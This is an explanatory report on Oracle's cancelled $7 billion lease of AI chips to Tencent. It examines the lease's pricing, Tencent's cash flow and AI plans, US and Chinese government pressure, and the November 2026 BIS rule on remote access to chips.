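The price is hardest to explain if the chips were B200s. The B200 servers that Aolani planned to buy for ByteDance would cost roughly $69,000 per chip, while Tencent's rent comes to $70,000 per chip over five years. If Oracle's hardware cost as much as Aolani's, the rent would cover the servers but leave almost nothing for buildings, electricity or interest. Oracle surely buys on better terms than a small neocloud, but probably not by enough to make the lease attractive. It seems more likely that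 many of the chips were cheaper models, or that the $7 billion excludes some of Tencent's charges.

Without knowing the chip model, nobody can say which market price to compare with $1.60, or conclude that Tencent got a 43% discount. If the chips were A100s, $1.60 might not be cheap.

Prices also differ in which services they include. Keenable (2026) compared H100 prices at 13 providers and left out taxes, attached storage, some data transfer charges and the cost of breaking a commitment, unless a provider's hourly rate already included them. Storage and data transfer can be substantial costs for a company training large models. Oracle may have included them in the $7 billion or charged for them separately.

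There is no single market price for renting AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes combining prices from large clouds, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers with surveys of contract prices because the quotes are so scattered. A five-year price, unlike a one-year price, also has to cover the years when the chips are old and worth less.

Rents were also rising. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract had climbed 40% from its low in October 2025. A price that Tencent negotiated in early 2026 could therefore have been ordinary when it signed but looked cheap by October 2026.

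### Why Tencent wanted the capacity

Tencent was behind its Chinese competitors in AI models. The Next Web's *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow* described it as the only one of China's biggest technology companies without a flagship model at the frontier. Tencent has its own family of models, Hunyuan (Hy for short), but had hedged by investing in DeepSeek and using DeepSeek's V4 model in its products.

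In July 2026 Tencent released the full version of Hy3, which it claimed performed significantly better than other models of its size and rivalled much larger open models. Tencent's *2026 Second Quarter Results Presentation* (2026) called Hy3 a stepping stone and announced that the company was training a larger model, Hy4, for release later in the year. Tencent was also expanding reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Larger models and more reinforcement learning both need more chips.

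Tencent executives said new computing capacity would go first to training bigger Hunyuan models and then to running them, according to Dina. Later, Tencent Cloud could rent capacity to other companies. The executives were talking about new capacity in general, and Tencent has not publicly linked these plans to the Oracle contract. But the same order is plausible for the lease, because other Chinese companies used chips in Southeast Asia mainly for training.

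Tencent needed more and more computing power to run its models. Customers were using about seven times as many tokens a day with Hy3 as with its preview version (tokens are the short pieces of text that providers count to measure use of a language model). Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy and its coding tool CodeBuddy were gaining users quickly. The company was also testing Xiaowei, an AI agent inside WeChat, on a small scale. WeChat and its mainland version, Weixin, together have 1.44 billion monthly users, so a full release could require a huge amount of computing power.

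Tencent Cloud was already renting chips to customers and could not meet demand. Its revenue grew by a little over 20% in the second quarter, and Tencent attributed part of the growth to AI services in its presentation, "although we are still compute constrained". Its international business was also growing rapidly, and chips in Southeast Asia would have been well placed to serve customers there. Renting out Oracle's chips would have made Tencent a middleman between Oracle and the people using its hardware. It is unknown whether the contract allowed this.

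Tencent executives also used the rental market to reassure investors. On the 12 August results call, the chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, argued that Tencent could earn a "decent return in an immediate timeframe" by renting out all its computing capacity. Tencent preferred to build its own models because it expected higher long-term returns. The president, Martin Lau, said that in the worst case, which he did not expect, Tencent could rent out the capacity and recover its costs.

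That argument is more convincing for chips Tencent owns than for chips it leases. A company that owns its chips can keep running them, or sell them, as long as anyone wants them. With a lease, Tencent could recover its costs only while Oracle kept providing the chips and market rents stayed above what it was paying Oracle.

### Tencent's spending in the second quarter of 2026

Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) reports capital expenditure of 52.8 billion yuan for the three months to 30 June (about $7.8 billion at the exchange rate the company used), up 176% from a year earlier and 65% from the previous quarter. The Oracle lease was large for the rental market, but its full five-year price of about 48 billion yuan was less than Tencent's capital expenditure in that quarter.

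Free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after it has paid for its investments, was minus 13.8 billion yuan. Tencent calculates it as follows:

| Second quarter of 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Net cash from operations | 52.7 |
| Capital expenditure payments | −59.3 |
| Payments for media content | −5.0 |
| Payments on lease liabilities | −2.2 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−13.8** |

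Capital expenditure payments exceed the 52.8 billion yuan of recorded capital expenditure because companies do not always pay for equipment in the quarter they record it.

The chief financial officer, John Lo, attributed the negative figure to heavy spending on AI infrastructure and to prepayments for computing capacity. Tencent had already subtracted the prepayments to get the 52.7 billion yuan from operations. It said free cash flow would have been positive 37.6 billion yuan without them. The prepayments therefore came to 51.4 billion yuan, or about $7.5 billion, almost as much as Tencent recorded in capital expenditure in those three months.

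Tencent did not name the suppliers it had paid, but the $2.1 billion advance to Oracle is worth about 14.3 billion yuan, slightly more than the whole shortfall. If Tencent paid all of it in the second quarter, its free cash flow would have been roughly break-even without that payment. The advance would still be only 28% of the prepayments, so Tencent was also paying other suppliers large sums in advance.

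Tencent's accounts fit this explanation but do not prove it. Companies normally record payments for equipment as investment, but Tencent included these prepayments in its operating cash flow, as companies usually do with payments for services. On its balance sheet, long-term prepayments, deposits and other assets rose from 24.5 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 91.2 billion yuan six months later. The item covers other things too, but the size of the rise suggests that Tencent was paying for a lot of capacity that it would not use for at least a year.

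Dina, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that this was Tencent's first negative free cash flow in more than a decade. Caixin's *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026) called it the first since 2019. The two reports may define free cash flow differently. Tencent's shares fell more than 5% the morning after the results.

Tencent was still in no danger of running out of money. It held 511 billion yuan in cash and deposits and had 453 billion yuan of debt. In the same quarter it paid 41.6 billion yuan in dividends and spent 14.7 billion yuan on share buybacks, together more than the full price of the Oracle lease.

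## How the lease was cancelled: pressure from Washington and from Guangdong

The *Financial Times* reported the lease on 1 October 2026 and its cancellation five weeks later, on 4 November. Early coverage treated the lease as settled and lawful. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) described offshore cloud leasing as permitted under US rules, and on 9 October Patrizio still described a signed agreement. Any objections US officials had raised by then were not yet public.

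By the end of October, Chinese access to Nvidia chips had become a scandal in Washington. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US officials saw Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as the target of a Chinese spying operation. The story centred on his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company through which Alibaba reportedly uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) later published a letter in which senators said Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips since June 2024.

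On 3 November, the day of the US midterm elections, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity. The Oracle report appeared the next morning. *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) interprets the two reports as signs of closer US scrutiny of how Chinese firms get advanced chips through third parties. That is plausible, but no public evidence connects the Megaspeed affair with Oracle's decision, and officials may have approached Oracle before either report was published.

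### The report of 4 November

According to the Reuters summary in Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), US officials approached Oracle with concerns about the lease, and Oracle cancelled it after "bowing to pressure from the Trump administration". The *Financial Times* cited people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately confirm the story, and the two companies and the White House did not answer its questions.

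EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) attributes the report to two sources, the same number as for the October story, and they may be the same people. TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) and other outlets' stories relied on the same newspaper article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Oracle's silence is perhaps mild evidence that the report was right, because a company would have good reason to deny a false report that it had lost a $7 billion contract.

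The summary does not explain how the concerns officials raised became pressure that Oracle bowed to. An official who raises concerns may only be asking questions, or may be warning that the company will suffer if it goes ahead. The public accounts do not describe what the officials asked for or what they said would happen if Oracle refused.

They also do not identify the officials or their department. If the call came from BIS, Oracle might have faced a licence requirement. The Defense Department buys cloud services from Oracle but does not issue export licences. It is also unknown whether anyone put the concerns in writing, which would help distinguish a formal order from a request.

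The date of the approach is missing too. Oracle had no general duty to tell BIS who its tenants were, so officials could have learned of the lease from the newspaper in October and acted within weeks. But Tencent had probably signed by the end of June, and a contract for 100,000 chips involves a lot of people, so officials may well have heard about it during the summer and taken months to persuade Oracle.

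### A signed contract or a proposal

Some outlets made the lease sound less final than the *Financial Times* did. EconoTimes called it "proposed" and referred to a "plan" for Tencent to use as many as 100,000 chips. Business Standard also used "proposed" in its subheading, but the Reuters text underneath describes a contract and a lease to which Tencent "had agreed". According to a note on the page, Business Standard's staff may have reworked the headline, so "proposed" could easily have come from them rather than Reuters.

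The evidence suggests that the two companies had signed a contract. Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, reported the signing in both October and November, and Tencent's large prepayments for computing capacity in the second quarter are consistent with a contract already in force. If the companies were still negotiating, Oracle could have walked away at little cost, but cancelling a signed contract raises the questions of who pays for the breach and what happens to the customer's advance.

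ServerNews' *Oracle отказалась от облачной ИИ-сделки с Tencent, лишившись многомиллиардного контракта* (2026), a Russian article based on Data Center Dynamics, reports that the companies ended the deal weeks after signing it. That timing is probably counted from the first news of the signing rather than the signing itself.

### The visits from Guangdong

Tencent was also under pressure at home. The *Financial Times* reported that top officials from Guangdong, the southern province where Tencent is based, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. Reuters and TechNode repeat this, but neither says that it contributed to the cancellation.

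Other accounts give the visits more weight. Stan introduces them by saying that pressure also came from Beijing. Prior (2026) goes further with the headline *Caught Between Washington And Beijing*, which puts Oracle itself between the two governments. But the officials were provincial, and they visited Tencent, not Oracle. Guangdong's leaders answer to Beijing and may have been carrying out national policy, but they also had a local interest, because Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is based in the Guangdong city of Shenzhen, as is Tencent.

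Beijing had already shown it was willing to interfere with Tencent's chip supply. Liu (2025), in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*, reported that China's internet regulator had ordered Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and others to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips. The Guangdong officials reportedly made only a request, and nothing in the summaries indicates that they mentioned Oracle or told Tencent to stop renting chips abroad.

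A Chinese company can still find it hard to refuse a request from senior officials. Tencent learned this in 2021, when regulators stopped approving new video games for about nine months and forced it to give up exclusive music rights. It needs official goodwill for its games, payments, data centres and other businesses.

The visits also make sense as an extension of Beijing's import policy. The Chinese government was limiting imports of the H200 to try to create demand for domestic processors. A company that could rent 100,000 foreign chips in Southeast Asia had less need for domestic ones. The rental did not pass through Chinese customs, where officials could have stopped it, but they could ask the customer directly.

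The visits probably did not end the lease by themselves. In all the accounts, Oracle cancelled the lease, but if Guangdong's request had been decisive, Tencent would probably have withdrawn. Tencent may still have resisted the cancellation less because its own government disliked its dependence on foreign chips. It would have found it awkward to ask Chinese diplomats to defend the lease while provincial officials were urging it to support domestic suppliers. How much this mattered depends partly on when the visits took place, which is not given in the summaries.

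### Official statements

No explanation of the cancellation from Oracle, Tencent, the White House or China's commerce and foreign ministries has been widely reported. Tencent had defended overseas rentals before. When the *Financial Times* asked in December 2025 about its use of Datasection's chips, Tencent said that it complied with all applicable laws and that its use of cloud services was "transparent and legal", according to Benzinga.

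Over the next eight days, members of Congress wrote several letters about Chinese access to advanced chips, but they asked about Nvidia. On 5 November John Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees asked Huang for a closed-door briefing. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) summarises their letter, which dealt with Megaspeed and Nvidia's protection against spying.

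A week later the chairmen made a second request and added Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to the people they wanted to question, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The announced subject was again Nvidia, though Kessler would also be a natural person to ask about Oracle, since his bureau would have issued any formal licence requirement.

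In their letter of 11 November, the senators told the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, or to companies that might divert them there, and asked for written confirmation by 17 November. A lease sends no chips to China, and nobody has accused Oracle of diverting any, so records of the approach to Oracle could fall outside the request unless officials interpreted it broadly.

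Moolenaar did press another American company about a Chinese customer. On 18 November, two weeks after the cancellation was reported, his committee published *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026). Such a public appeal has no legal force, but the company has to consider what the chairman of a congressional committee might do next.

### How Washington could stop a lawful contract

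No source shows whether US officials did more than raise concerns with Oracle. They could have pressed the company in several ways without a new rule, and earlier cases show how each could work.

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company. Lawyers call the notice an "is informed" letter, because the EAR allow BIS to inform a company that a particular transaction needs a licence. BIS must tie the requirement to a risk that the regulations cover, such as military use. It can give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS does not normally publish these letters, so the public usually learns of them only when the recipient tells its investors or someone leaks them.

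Nvidia received such a notice on 26 August 2022, which immediately required it to have a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed the requirement five days later and warned that it could lose about $400 million of sales that quarter. BIS issued its general controls six weeks after the notice. In April 2025 it used another notice to restrict the H20, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

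Other suppliers have also received such letters, which can stop lawful business overnight. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to stop supplying certain AI chips to Chinese customers. In May 2025 BIS sent letters to companies that sell chip-design software, including Synopsys, and withdrew them about five weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

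A letter to Oracle would have been harder to write because the earlier letters concerned products going to a customer, while Oracle's chips were to stay with Oracle. BIS could have required a licence for new deliveries to the data centres, but that would not have affected any chips already installed there. To restrict the service itself, BIS could have used its power to require a licence when a US company supports weapons programmes or military intelligence. It can invoke that power by notifying a company individually, but it would have had to conclude that the lease could involve such support.

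BIS could have cited the Defense Department's January 2025 decision to add Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent called the decision a mistake. The listing does not prohibit American companies from doing business with Tencent or establish that Tencent would train military models on rented chips. But it might have been enough for a cautious lawyer at Oracle to take a warning from BIS seriously.

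### Licences and federal business

Officials could also have pressured Oracle through its need for government approval elsewhere. Oracle is a partner in Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre project in Abu Dhabi, and advanced chips bound for the United Arab Emirates need a BIS licence. Officials would not have had to threaten to block the chips, because licences can take months and applicants rarely learn exactly why.

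The Trump administration had bargained over licences with individual companies before. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. The later H200 policy involved a larger payment, a 25% tariff that the government collected when the chips entered the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. The senior Democrats on two congressional committees called this an unconstitutional tax on exports in a letter of 12 November (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

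Both arrangements allowed sales to go ahead, so they are imperfect precedents for stopping one. They do show that the administration saw licences as negotiable. The same letter also complained that the Commerce Department had suspended an investigation of Megaspeed after hearing from Nvidia. If that is true, private contacts between companies and export officials could also work in the companies' favour.

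Oracle has a lot of other business with the government. Since 2022 it has competed with Amazon, Google and Microsoft for work under a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total. Oracle's share is probably worth less than the Tencent lease. But Oracle also owns 15% of the joint venture that took over TikTok's US business in January 2026 and looks after the app's data, a role that depended on Trump's approval. Because it hosts Pentagon data, Oracle might also not have wanted to explain why it was renting 100,000 chips to a company on the Pentagon's own list.

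Trump had shown that he would use federal business as leverage. In March 2025 he ordered agencies to end contracts with law firms he considered hostile and to review their clients' contracts. Several other firms made deals with him to avoid similar treatment, while firms that sued won in court. That August he demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his investments in China. Tan kept his job, but two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in exchange for federal funding, most of which had already been promised to Intel as grants.

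### A warning before a rule

Officials may not have needed any of this if they could warn Oracle that a new rule would soon require a licence to bring more chips into data centres serving Tencent. BIS issued that remote access rule less than two weeks after the cancellation was reported. Agencies seldom write a complicated regulation that quickly, so officials were probably already working on it when they approached Oracle.

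A close precedent dates from 2022, when Apple was considering buying memory chips from the Chinese company YMTC, which it could legally do. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now secretary of state, told the *Financial Times* that Apple would face intense federal scrutiny if it went ahead. Nikkei Asia reported in October that Apple had put the plan on hold, and BIS added YMTC to the Entity List two months later.

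In the other case, the executive branch made the request. Bloomberg reported that in late 2023 the Biden administration had asked ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to cancel some shipments to China weeks before restrictions on them took full effect. The request was informal, but on 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked its licence for the shipments.

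A warning fits the timing best of the possible means of pressure, though the timing is the only evidence for it. A warning would also have been the easiest for Oracle to accept. Rents for AI chips had risen since the start of the year, and Tencent's price looked low by October. If Oracle expected to lose the lease to a new rule anyway, it could cancel early, please the administration and look for a customer who would pay more.

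## What the cancellation meant for Tencent and Oracle

The cancellation removed about 1% of the business Oracle had under contract. Tencent lost access to a larger number of advanced chips than it could expect to get from all its known alternatives combined, though it has ways to reduce the number it needs.

### Tencent's third quarter

Tencent's capital expenditure rose to 81.4 billion yuan (about $12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, from 52.8 billion in the second quarter and 13.0 billion a year earlier, according to its *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業绩公布* (2026). That figure mainly covers computers, data centres and other assets Tencent owns, so rent for Oracle's chips would have been an additional expense. Tencent published the results on 18 November, two weeks after the *Financial Times* reported the cancellation. They cannot show the effect of losing the lease, which was still in place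 when the quarter ended on 30 September.

Tencent went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan to net debt of 13.7 billion in three months. Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8% as AI spending drives free cash flow* reported that free cash flow was negative again. Adjusted operating profit fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan. Without the new AI products, it would have risen 8% to 83.3 billion, so those products were costing Tencent about 15 billion yuan a quarter.

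The cancellation saved Tencent money. If it had already paid Oracle the 30% advance, it no longer owed the other $4.9 billion, about 40% of one quarter's capital expenditure. But Tencent could afford the chips, and its difficulty was finding a company that was allowed to supply them.

On the results call, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing power abroad, whether rented or self-built. He said this would affect training and might delay the release of Tencent's next model, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Lau was answering a general question about chip restrictions, and BIS had already issued its remote access rule. He may have been thinking more of that rule than of the Oracle lease, which Yicai's account does not mention.

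The delay would affect the successor to Hy4. Tencent released Hy4 in early November, around the time the cancellation became public, and on 6 November it was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents.

Tencent's cloud business seemed to be coping with the chip limits. Its revenue grew 35% from a year earlier, partly because Tencent had given more computing power to customers who rent chips or pay to use its models. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said he had not yet seen the limits harm the business, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). Tencent was probably not desperate for chips of every kind, since it was renting out more of them, but those chips may not have been suitable for training its largest models.

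### What Tencent could use instead

The table compares the lease with Tencent's other known sources of Nvidia chips. The RTX Pro 5500 row is the least certain. It assumes that Nvidia fills 5% to 10% of the 3 million orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, that Tencent gets a third of those cards, and that each card stays below the main US control threshold, which would make it less than a third as powerful as an H200.

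| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle lease (cancelled) | about 100,000 | 100,000 if H200s, 230,000 if B200s |
| H200s delivered to Tencent in China | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nscale, Indonesia (planned) | 6,000 GB300s | 14,000 |
| Datasection, Japan and Australia | much of 15,000 B200s and B300s | up to 34,000 |
| RTX Pro 5500 cards | 50,000 to 100,000 | at most 15,000 to 30,000 |

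Even at the top of every range, the four alternatives add up to 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than the lease would have supplied under the lower assumption about its chips. Tencent already had or had ordered most of this capacity before Oracle cancelled, so most of it does not replace the lease. If Nvidia can fill only 1% of the card orders, as a later report suggested, Tencent's share of the cards would provide a few thousand H100-equivalents.

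The graphics cards are also poorly suited to training models. Nvidia's recent cards of this type have lacked the fast direct links between chips that large training runs depend on, so Tencent would probably use them to run finished models.

The H200 could have come closest to replacing the lease. Tencent's US licence reportedly covered as many H200s as there were chips in the Oracle contract. Nvidia had stopped shipping more, but if Beijing let the H200s stored in Hong Kong onto the mainland, and enough of them were meant for Tencent, the company could replace much of the lost capacity without help from Washington.

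### Chinese chips and cheaper models

Tencent's executives were more confident about inference than about training. Mitchell said on the call that Chinese chips already worked well for running efficient models such as Hy4 flash, a cheaper version of Hy4. The chips were producing far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier, and the company was still buying more chips. Lau thought all Chinese AI companies would eventually depend on domestic chips. Neither man named the chips or gave quantities in the published accounts of the call.

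Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 would have a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half that of an H200. Tencent would need about 200,000 of them to match the peak speed of 100,000 H200s, and more if its engineers could not use them as efficiently.

Tencent also backs a Chinese chipmaker, Enflame, whose share price nearly tripled in its Shanghai debut in September, as Dina noted. The rise in its share price is weak evidence of how many chips Enflame can deliver. Its 2024 revenue was about 720 million yuan, or $100 million, while Oracle's lease averaged $1.4 billion a year. Enflame may well have grown a lot since then, but it would have to be many times larger to replace the lease by itself.

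Chinese chips can still help with training indirectly, since each query that Tencent moves to a domestic chip frees time on an Nvidia chip. The benefit is limited because the Nvidia chips freed in China are mostly older or weaker than the ones Tencent hoped to use abroad.

More efficient models reduce the number of chips Tencent needs. Tencent said its WeChat agent, Xiaowei, had 30 million daily users and ran on a specialised model that was cheap to operate. It expected offering Xiaowei to all 1.4 billion WeChat users to cost less per quarter than its Yuanbao chatbot had cost earlier in the year. If that forecast is right, the full release will need much less computing power than one would expect for that many users.

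Lau also said that computing efficiency was doubling every year in both training and inference. At that rate, losing the lease would set Tencent back by about a year if Oracle's chips would have doubled its training capacity, or by about four months if they would have added a quarter. Efficiency gains would not help Tencent catch up with its competitors, though, because those companies can use most of the same techniques.

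### How much business Oracle lost

Oracle had revenue of $67.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 31 May 2026 and expects at least $90 billion in the current one. At $1.4 billion a year, the Tencent lease would have added about 2% to last year's revenue.

Oracle's backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, was $664 billion on 31 August. The lease's total value of $7 billion equals about 1% of that. *Oracle Just Walked Away From a $7 Billion Tencent AI Deal* (Ehsan, 2026) applies the 1% figure to the lease's annual value of $1.4 billion, which is about 0.2% of the backlog. It is unknown whether Oracle ever included the lease in its backlog.

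Tencent's 100,000 chips would have been a modest order for Oracle. Oracle (2026) reported on 10 September that it had delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers since the end of May, so Tencent's order equalled about five weeks of deliveries. Oracle had also signed more than $30 billion of new AI cloud contracts between June and August.

### Why an advance payment mattered

A cloud provider has to buy servers before it can charge for their use. Between June and August, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital investment, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion. Its operations brought in $23.1 billion of cash, but $11.4 billion of that was large customer prepayments. Free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, and without those prepayments it would have been minus $16.8 billion.

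In June, Oracle (2026) told investors that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts, which reduced how much it had to raise. Its chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, expected prepayments and timing effects to cover $20 billion to $25 billion of capital spending in the fiscal year to May 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tencent's $2.1 billion advance would be about a tenth of that, so the advance was a larger share of Oracle's financing than the lease was of its revenue.

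Oracle already had about $125 billion of debt at the end of August. Its interest bill for the quarter was $1.43 billion, slightly more than Tencent would have paid under the lease in an average year.

Borrowing more was expensive for Oracle. In June it had said it did not expect to issue any more debt in 2026, but on 2 November it priced a sale of $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in bonds. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reported that the shares sold at $116 each, 11.2% below their closing price on 30 October. The bonds, due between 2029 and 2046, pay 7% to 8.65% interest, with an average of 7.8% weighted by amount sold. At that average rate, Oracle would pay about $163 million a year to borrow the $2.1 billion that Tencent was to provide in advance.

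Oracle had also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new financing through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing, and the November sale used up that allowance. Oracle would therefore have to cover any later shortfall with its own cash or with funding from its suppliers or customers. This made customer advances more useful at the same time that Oracle gave up the one from the cancelled Tencent lease.

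Oracle could manage without Tencent's money. It held $36.4 billion in cash at the end of August and later added nearly $20 billion from the sale. In a statement posted on 23 November, Oracle said it was "fully funded for this investment cycle" and could fulfil its much larger contract with OpenAI.

### Oracle's shares around the two reports

Oracle's shares had fallen 29.5% in 2026 before news of the lease came out. They barely moved on 1 October, the day after the *Financial Times* published its report in the United States. They rose 14% on 28 October, when Oracle set the limit on fundraising and targeted $30 billion in free cash flow for fiscal 2029 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*).

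The share and bond sale makes it harder to tell how the cancellation affected Oracle's stock. The stock closed at $130.67 on Friday 30 October. Oracle announced the sale on Monday morning, and the shares were down 3.5% before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). They closed that day at about $119. On Tuesday they recovered to $126.19, a rise that *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding Overhang* (Moadel, 2026) linked to the completed pricing of the sale.

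The report of the cancellation appeared before US trading began on Wednesday 4 November, the day Oracle expected the sale to close. Oracle's shares traded as high as $129.85 that day and closed at $123.77, down 1.92%. Ehsan found no source that connected the fall with the report. The fall reduced Oracle's market value by about $7 billion. This matches the price of the lease but is not evidence of a connection, because shareholders would have lost the profit on the contract, not all of its revenue.

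Ehsan considers ByteDance a greater risk to Oracle than the loss of Tencent, because ByteDance's leases in Malaysia could come under the same political pressure.

### The advance and the chips

Neither company has disclosed whether Tencent paid the $2.1 billion or whether Oracle returned it. Tencent's second-quarter accounts suggest that it had paid at least part of the sum, and Oracle's accounts are consistent with this. Oracle recorded $4.6 billion of large customer prepayments between March and May 2026, after none in the previous three quarters, and then the $11.4 billion between June and August. But Oracle did not name the customers, and other contracts could explain the whole amount.

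A refund might also be hard to spot. Mitchell said Tencent's prepayments had been abnormally high in the second and third quarters and would now fall, and might even reverse in some quarters. A refund from Oracle would fit that description, but so would Tencent using up computing power it had already paid for. Oracle could also have let Tencent spend the advance on other services.

It is also unclear whether either company owed the other compensation. Contracts of this size often excuse a supplier when a law or government order prevents it from delivering. If US officials only raised concerns, Oracle may have had a weaker excuse, depending on the contract's wording. Tencent could then have claimed the extra cost of renting similar chips elsewhere. But it might have preferred a quick refund to a public dispute over a lease that neither government liked.

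Oracle's profits depend more on what it did with the capacity. In September it told investors that demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply, so it had a good chance of finding other tenants, although some may not want chips in Southeast Asia. If all 100,000 chips were already installed, Oracle would lose about $117 million in rent, at Tencent's price, for each month without a tenant. A new tenant paying ten cents more per chip-hour would bring in an extra $438 million over five years.

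## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS's remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed the gap that the Oracle lease had used. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, but a company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. BIS also imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies.

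### From draft to regulation

On 12 November, eight days after the report of Oracle's cancellation, The Information reported that the Commerce Department was finishing the rule, citing two people familiar with the process (*Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*). The BIS press release is dated Sunday 15 November. The text went on public inspection the next day and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's journal of regulations, on Thursday 19 November.

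New shipments have needed licences since 19 November, apart from a conditional 30-day exemption for some chips already in transit. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have a 90-day grace period. Two news reports gave the wrong start date for the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from 16 November, says the rule took effect immediately. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect after 90 days.

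Agencies usually publish a proposed rule and collect comments before finalizing it. BIS instead issued an interim final rule, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for giving no prior notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the rule afterwards.

### Megaspeed and the change of chief executive at Nvidia

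The rule came out during the controversy over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed.

The Commerce Department also faced criticism from inside the government. ABC News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused it of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On 16 November President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

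That evening the Commerce and Justice departments defended their record in a joint statement. They said Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with the Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

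The affair probably affected the rule's timing more than its existence. The House had voted in January to give BIS power over remote access, and lawyers and journalists who followed the subject had expected a BIS rule for some time. But the Commerce Department had been accused of being slow, which gave it a strong reason to publish quickly, and The Information noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

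Megaspeed may also help explain why BIS put two quite different licence requirements into one document. Officials associated the company with both renting chips to Chinese customers and smuggling. The data centre control covers renting, and BIS justified the requirement for the five countries by the risk of diversion, meaning that goods end up somewhere the exporter had no permission to send them.

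### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oddly said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and written its rule. The council coordinates foreign and defence policy in the White House.

Other departments often comment on BIS rules, but BIS normally writes them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS did not explain why it included the statement. It could be a courtesy to the Treasury, or a way for Commerce officials to distance themselves from a rule they had not wanted. The second explanation fits the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick, but nobody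 involved has confirmed it.

The statement probably makes no legal difference. Commerce issued the rule under its own powers, and the rule lists two BIS officials as contacts for questions. The statement may matter in practice to companies that need an unclear phrase explained, because the officials who answer may not have written it.

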